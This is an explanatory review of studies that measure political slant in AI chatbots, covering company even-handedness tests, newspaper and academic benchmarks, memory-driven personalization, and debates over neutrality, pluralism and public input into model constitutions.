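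OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, and the company attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) searched 1.77 million real prompts to various chatbots and classified 32,100 as political, or 1.8 percent, counting only those in English. If ChatGPT had the same share, 0.01 percent of all responses would be roughly one in 180 of the political ones. If only one prompt in a thousand were political, it would be one in ten. OpenAI didn't give the share, so nobody can work out from its figure how often a person who asks about politics gets a slanted answer.

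Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

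A model can get a high score without balancing each answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but did so in only 46 percent of its responses. Omitting them is acceptable in a persuasive essay, since the user asked for one side.

The conditions were also unequal. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' standing instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic had recently added a passage on political balance to Claude's instructions, but Gemini still came first. Newer Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

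### Models as graders

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded answers that included its own, and GPT-5 thinking did the same in OpenAI's. This is a concern because model graders may favor text that resembles their own, according to earlier work reviewed in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). The companies also had a stake in the results. When Anthropic published its test, Fortune (2025) noted that a presidential order had recently barred federal agencies from buying ideologically slanted AI, and that the White House's AI czar had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology.

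Claude seems unlikely to have crudely favored itself when grading, because it ranked two competitors higher. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. But graders often agree by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed a random 90 percent of pairs would agree on 82 percent of them. Two models trained on similar text could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

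Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In these pairs, one answer only called the issue complex, or one side got a visibly better argument. The gap between the graders was widest for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on how strictly a grader interprets "even-handed".

Outside researchers can avoid some of this. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, used a judge from a model family that was not under test, added a second judge from another family, hid the countries' names in some of the answers, and had two people score 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. These steps would not address the other objection to companies testing themselves, which is that they choose what counts as fair and then train for it. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer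 so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and its test rewards much the same behavior. The company published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can rerun the test, but they would still be using the company's definition of fairness.

### Thirty words on a contested question

The Washington Post defined slant differently. In Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), six models answered neutrally worded political questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

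The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya (which the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative), 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the remaining 93 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but fewer than it gave left-leaning ones.

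OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings. The Post had asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, because Claude usually has more room for context. Gemini's results show that 30 words are enough for two sides, but within that limit a model can either give one argument properly or mention two. A model that puts the strongest consideration first and the objections later will look one-sided if the limit leaves no room for the objections. The Post's instructions also ruled out the first person, and with it the usual disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions.

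A score of 93 percent isn't obviously the better one, either. When asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favor. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions on the test's topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a balanced answer would misinform. That may be true of a few questions, but hardly of those about the electoral college or tax rates.

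In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of anonymized answers to 30 questions from 24 models and asked them to judge the slant. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 evaluations, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw a left slant in nearly every model's answer. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least.

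Democrats' agreement is the strongest part of this evidence, since they had the least reason to complain. When the researchers added an instruction to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially Republicans, and trusted the answers more. A one-line instruction therefore seems to change much of what people perceive as slant. Hall acknowledges that the method has a weakness, because how slanted an answer seems does not show whether it is correct. He calls neutrality "not a panacea".

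### Six models in a Swedish election

All the tests of written answers so far used American politics as the reference point. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the politics of Sweden, a country with eight parties, before its parliamentary election of September 2026. It took most of its 107 issues from the online questionnaires Swedish voters use to find their closest party, and combined them with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral, a favorable and an unfavorable version. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

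A grader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text's stance on the proposition from −2 (only against) to 2 (only in favor). The researchers averaged the ratings for each issue and compared them with the parties' positions on 97 of the issues. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Bruinsma concludes in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that one can't say the models support any party.

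The conclusion is fair, but the "middle ground" may partly result from the scoring method. The questionnaires give parties no neutral option, so every party position is −2, −1, 1 or 2. A text that takes no side scores 0, which puts it 1 point from a party that agrees and 2 points from a party that completely agrees. A neutral model will therefore seem closest to whichever party has the mildest positions. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

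Models also tend to support a proposition as worded, even in the neutral version. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), two roughly opposite policies. Over a mixed list of left-wing and right-wing proposals, this tendency cancels out, so the overall result looks moderate.

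That explanation doesn't account for Grok, which opposed the third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (1.92). Grok also favored making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (1.22), on which the other models averaged about zero, and was harsher on crime. Over all 97 issues, though, it was equally close to the Social Democrats and the center-right Moderates, so its conservatism is concentrated in certain topics. The Post noticed something similar on trans rights. The Swedish results depend on one model's labels for the texts, which the team had not finished checking against human judgments.

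IssueBench had earlier found eight models closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 20 American issues. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the contrast reflects differences between the two countries. Swedish politics is generally further left on taxes and welfare, so text that is left of center in the United States can be unremarkable in Sweden.

### ChatGPT with a memory

The Swedish researchers sent their prompts without any user history, as nearly all such tests do. But ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations, and in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments a single sentence about the asker's politics changed many answers. Princeton researchers looked for this effect in real accounts just before the November 2026 US midterms. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) gives their preliminary results.

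The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions to measure how much answers differ when nothing about the user has changed. Two models from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to 3 (Republican) without being told which answers had used memory.

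Memory moved answers toward the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Answers to Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions, so the gap memory opens between them is about twice as large. The effect is small, far smaller than when a user announces a party in the prompt, but people get it without asking for it and can't see the answer they would have got without memory. Some answers also changed much more than the average. For one Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, the judges gave the answer without memory a 0 and the personalized answer, which recommended the Democratic candidate, a −3.

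The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly differed between the two conditions, so the Algorithms+Elections Project attributes the slant mainly to what the answers emphasize.

### Why the results disagree

Four companies' models appear in three of these tests, and DeepSeek's in two:

| Models from | Even-handed with paired requests (Anthropic) | Only left-leaning arguments in 30 words (Schaul) | Swedish issues with mostly neutral texts (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
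|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 77 of 107 |
| Anthropic | 95% | 43% | 31 of 107 |
| Google | 97% | 7% | 43 of 107 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 9 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | – | 70% | 11 of 107 |

The model versions differ from column to column (Anthropic's row shows Opus 4.1, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6), but that is probably not the main reason the results disagree. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when each asks for help, while the Post measured balance within one short answer. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue for abolition when someone asks whether to keep it. Grok's good result on Anthropic's test is therefore consistent with its poor result on the Post's.

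OpenAI's results are harder to explain, because its models were the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish test, a few weeks apart. The Swedish texts could be many times longer, which leaves room for opposing views, but the language, topics and tasks also differed. Running the Post's questions with and without the word limit would show how much of the 80 percent is due to the limit.

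The Swedish study's distance from national parties is also a separate measure. It depends on which parties a country has, and a model could keep the same distances while its answers became longer, shorter or better balanced. Princeton measured how a model's answers change between users, which is independent of all these measures. A chatbot that favored Democrats when talking to Democrats and Republicans when talking to Republicans could get perfect scores in every column of the table, because the prompts behind those columns included no user history.

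## Whose values should a model reflect?

A chatbot's slant would matter less if people ignored it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. The team, based mainly at the University of Washington, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants did not know that the versions differed.

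In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. People whose chatbot opposed their own politics changed their budgets the most:

| Average change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
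| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last are too large to attribute to chance. In the other task, participants rated their support for little-known policies, such as covenant marriage (marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after asking the chatbot about them. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favorable to conservative policies than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot became less favorable. About 54 percent of participants who talked to a biased chatbot noticed the bias. Their views shifted about as much as those of participants who didn't notice, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

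Participants typically sent only about five messages, so these are large effects for a short conversation. But the researchers had told the chatbots to take sides, which gave them a much stronger slant than an ordinary assistant has. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and measured opinions immediately after the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that a slanted chatbot can change people's opinions, but not how much an ordinary assistant's slant does.

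### Why a mismatch is not yet a fault

If chatbots influence people, it matters which values they express. Surveys can show where a model's answers differ from a population's, but calling the difference a fault requires a premise about what the model should match, which no survey can supply. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 answered that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders gave that answer, but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan did. The model badly misrepresents Tajik opinion, yet hardly anyone would want its developer to correct that. Santurkar and colleagues warned against using OpinionQA as a target for much the same reason.

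A model also can't match everyone. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B answer yes to a question, and a model answers yes with probability *p*. With only two options, the Wasserstein distance is simply the gap between the two shares of yes answers, so the model's distances from the two groups add up to

$$|p-0.8|+|p-0.2|\;\ge\;0.6$$

The sum of the model's distances from the two groups is 0.6 for any *p* between 0.2 and 0.8, and larger outside that range. Changing *p* within the range moves the model closer to one group and farther from the other by the same amount.

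The total therefore can't tell a developer which *p* to choose. Suppose also that group A makes up 60 percent of the population. Three rules that all sound fair then give three different answers:

| Rule | Model's share of yes | Match with A | Match with B | Average match per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average match | 80% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Copy the whole population | 56% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
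| Treat the groups equally | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Maximizing the average gives the larger group everything it wants, even though it is only slightly larger. Someone has to decide whether that is fair. The only way to avoid the 0.6 limit is to stop giving everyone the same pattern of answers.

### Neutrality

A company with customers in both groups has an obvious reason to side with neither. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be politically even-handed, and both publish scores for it. There is also a democratic argument for even-handedness, because a handful of companies write the rules for assistants that a large part of the electorate uses. If slanted answers change the views of people who don't notice the slant, those companies should try to keep it out of their assistants.

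The US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. An executive order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

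The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply this. They must write the principles into new contracts, and had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Agencies can ask sellers for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts, and can end a contract if a seller refuses to correct violations. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

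The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to "ensure" that a model complied, while an earlier draft had asked only for commercial efforts, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The draft also let the government test models at any time with benchmarks it didn't have to disclose beforehand. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to several parts, including the neutrality principles, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The agency issued a final version on October 1, before formal rulemaking, with some changes in response to comments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition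 policy for new contracts* (2026). It took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

The order bans only "intentionally" encoding judgments, so a model that absorbed a lean from its training text without anyone wanting it to arguably complies. Much of the slant researchers have measured may have arisen this way.

A bigger difficulty is that someone has to choose the midpoint that neutrality requires. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that there is no widely accepted definition of neutrality, and that the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of ideological bias. Many social scientists treat both as research topics. A model takes a side whether it presents systemic racism as fact or as dogma.

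A method from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, trains a model toward a midpoint between left and right. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for unequal treatment of comparable topics. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering narrower criticisms instead. To make a small open model more even, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then gave the highest reward to answers halfway between the two. The model's score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, higher than any commercial model's in their tests.

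That is a real improvement on their measure, but the midpoint depends on the two answers that define it. If Gemini had written a more extreme right-leaning answer, the midpoint would have moved right, and an answer that earned full marks would have counted as left-leaning. The pairs involve similar choices. Someone decided that Reagan is the counterpart of Obama, and someone has to decide which topics get a pair at all, since nobody trains models to be balanced about slavery, for example.

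Even a neutral explanation can have a political effect. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal side on policies that liberals usually support. Most participants began by asking it what the policy was.

### Representing a variety of views

Another approach is to stop looking for one acceptable answer. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI to serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which can be illustrated with a question about abortion:

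- **Overton pluralism:** the model sets out the range of reasonable views on abortion. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions a society finds acceptable.)
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a particular perspective, such as a Catholic or a feminist one, when a user or developer asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many answers, the model takes each position as often as the population does.

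The case for all three is that people often still disagree about values after they have full information and have discussed them honestly. If so, averaging their views hides real differences among the people a model serves.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, so it has many of the same problems as midpoints. It also produces long answers, and a user who wants help with a decision may find a survey of opinion useless.

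Steerable pluralism is not bound by the 0.6 limit, since a model that knew who was asking could match its answers to each group. But models asked to speak for a country have often produced stereotypes, and a person's group is a poor guide to that person's views. A model that adapts without being asked can also create an echo chamber in which conservatives and liberals hear only their own side, and this would be worst if the model matched every user's opinions perfectly.

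Distributional pluralism makes sense for simulating a survey, but much less for giving advice, because each user usually gets one answer. A model that copied the distribution of opinion in Tajikistan would tell most people who asked that wife-beating is sometimes justifiable. A model matched to any other population would copy that population's prejudices too.

It's also hard to train a model to represent a culture without erasing the differences among its people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They had the models answer as particular people, described by country, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and compared each answer with the real person's. The cultural match rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

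The models' answers became much less diverse after this training. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between answers given for people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it. One version of Gemma 2 raised its match score by 2.2 points, but its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers for everyone. On average, the models trained on all 14 countries used between 1.1 and 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

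Part of this drop follows from how prediction works. If 60 percent of every group say yes, the best guess about each individual is yes, and a model that always makes the best guess will show no variety. But that doesn't explain everything. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of the human respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers, but "somewhat" would have done better by their own scoring rule.

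The loss of variety may not be inevitable, since training on survey answers had the opposite effect in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The two studies trained and measured their models differently, and it is unclear which differences explain the opposite results. A developer who reports a better cultural match should at least report diversity too.

### Asking the public

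A developer can also let other people choose the values. This is easiest with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. The model revises its answers to fit the principles, then learns from an AI's judgments about which answers fit them better. Because the principles are written down, the public can read and debate them and, in theory, write them.

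In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They did so through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The two models showed similar political leanings on OpinionQA.

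That last result is less surprising given how the organizers chose the principles. They favored statements supported across the participants' opinion groups, which removes most of the divisive ones. The procedure is good at finding what people share, such as the wish for an unbiased chatbot, but it can't determine what a model should do about divisive issues such as abortion.

OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers to contested questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised it in some places where they didn't.

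Anthropic's exercise left out everyone outside the US, as Pourdavood (2026) notes in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*. OpenAI's covered more countries, but 1,000 people are too few to represent the world in any detail. Split evenly across 20 countries, that would be 50 people per country, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if each sample were random. Both companies also designed the process themselves and decided what to do with the results.

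In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss how a publicly owned model might do better, using Denmark as their example. They insist that organizers state how much power participants have, because consulting people is different from being bound by their decisions. They would also record disagreement in the constitution. A rule would be labelled "settled" if people converge on it, "underdetermined" if the constitution deliberately leaves it open, and "contested" if a disagreement about values persists after informed discussion and divides social groups. A contested rule would appear in a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. Later readers could then see whether the same group kept losing.

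This deals with divisive statements on paper, but a user who asks about a contested matter still needs an answer. Beltoft and colleagues leave the choice of answer to the people who train and deploy the model, who could present all the versions, default to the main one or refer the question to a human. They also acknowledge that whoever sets up such a process makes value judgments before anyone has authorized them to.

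They also worry about sabotage. In their simulation, the constitution stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75 percent of the committee reviewing the proposals acted in good faith. Preventing sabotage therefore depends largely on how the committee is chosen.

### Human rights as a shared standard

Human rights are supposed to hold even when a majority rejects them, so they are an attractive standard when copying public opinion seems wrong. Nearly every government has formally endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Africa, the Arab countries and Southeast Asia have regional charters. A developer who relies on these rights can at least say that the company did not invent the standard.

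Zhou and colleagues asked whether making models less Western would bring them into conflict with rights. Five older models answered World Values Survey questions, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration or of a regional charter. Here the models run from most to least Western, by a correlation that is higher when a model's answers favor Western countries:

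| Model | Correlation with Western countries | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate rights. Some examples are clear, such as BLOOM's agreement that a man who can't father children "is not a real man", but the general pattern is weak. GPT-3.5 and Qwen are nearly tied under the Universal Declaration, and the most Western model did worst under the Southeast Asian one. GPT-4 may have done well more because it is the most capable of the five models than because it is Western.

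The judging adds further doubt. When asked how often authorities in a country prevent opposition candidates from running, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the answer describes an election, accurately or not, and doesn't endorse the practice. The judges agreed with human verdicts on 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers, but if violations were about as common in the sample as in the full results, a judge that never found a violation would have agreed on around 86 percent.

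The Universal Declaration of Human Rights would leave many questions open even if a perfect judge applied it. It doesn't mention abortion or say how high taxes should be. Where it does apply, someone still has to interpret it and weigh one right against another, and their own culture may influence how they do so.

Claude offers a partial test, because Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration for Claude's first constitution. Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers correlated best with the average answers of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and worst with those of Libya (0.28). The US came 14th, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers to check, Claude's answers were outside the range of all 90 national averages. Pourdavood calls this "beyond-human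 extremity", but that overstates the result, because the comparison is again with national averages, not individuals.

Pourdavood suspects that Claude's constitution explains the results. Many of its principles are superlatives, such as choosing the "least racist and sexist" response, and a model that applies them literally will give answers at the end of the scale. This is plausible, but GPT-4o, which wasn't trained with Claude's constitution, also gives homosexuality a 10 every time. Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without the constitution to compare, and he acknowledges that training text and human feedback could explain the results. The constitution's wording wasn't simply Western, either. According to the list of principles in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), one asked for the response least likely to offend "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort".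 The constitution may still have carried its writers' culture despite that principle. Anthropic has since replaced this constitution, so newer models may behave differently.

Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, for example from a parent whose son has just come out as gay. Adding "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries left the position implied by Claude's advice unchanged in 75 percent of the comparisons. When the position did change, it moved toward the named country's values only 60 percent of the time. Someone who believes in universal rights can welcome this, because a gay teenager in Egypt deserves the same respect as one in Sweden. But the teenager in Egypt may face very different dangers if he comes out publicly, and good advice would take account of them without treating him as less worthy.

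Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80 percent of its answers about gender and family, but in only 13 percent of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. This resembles a policy of treating equality as settled and other questions as open to debate, although in 76 percent of its answers on the moral questions, Claude set out several views and still leaned toward one.
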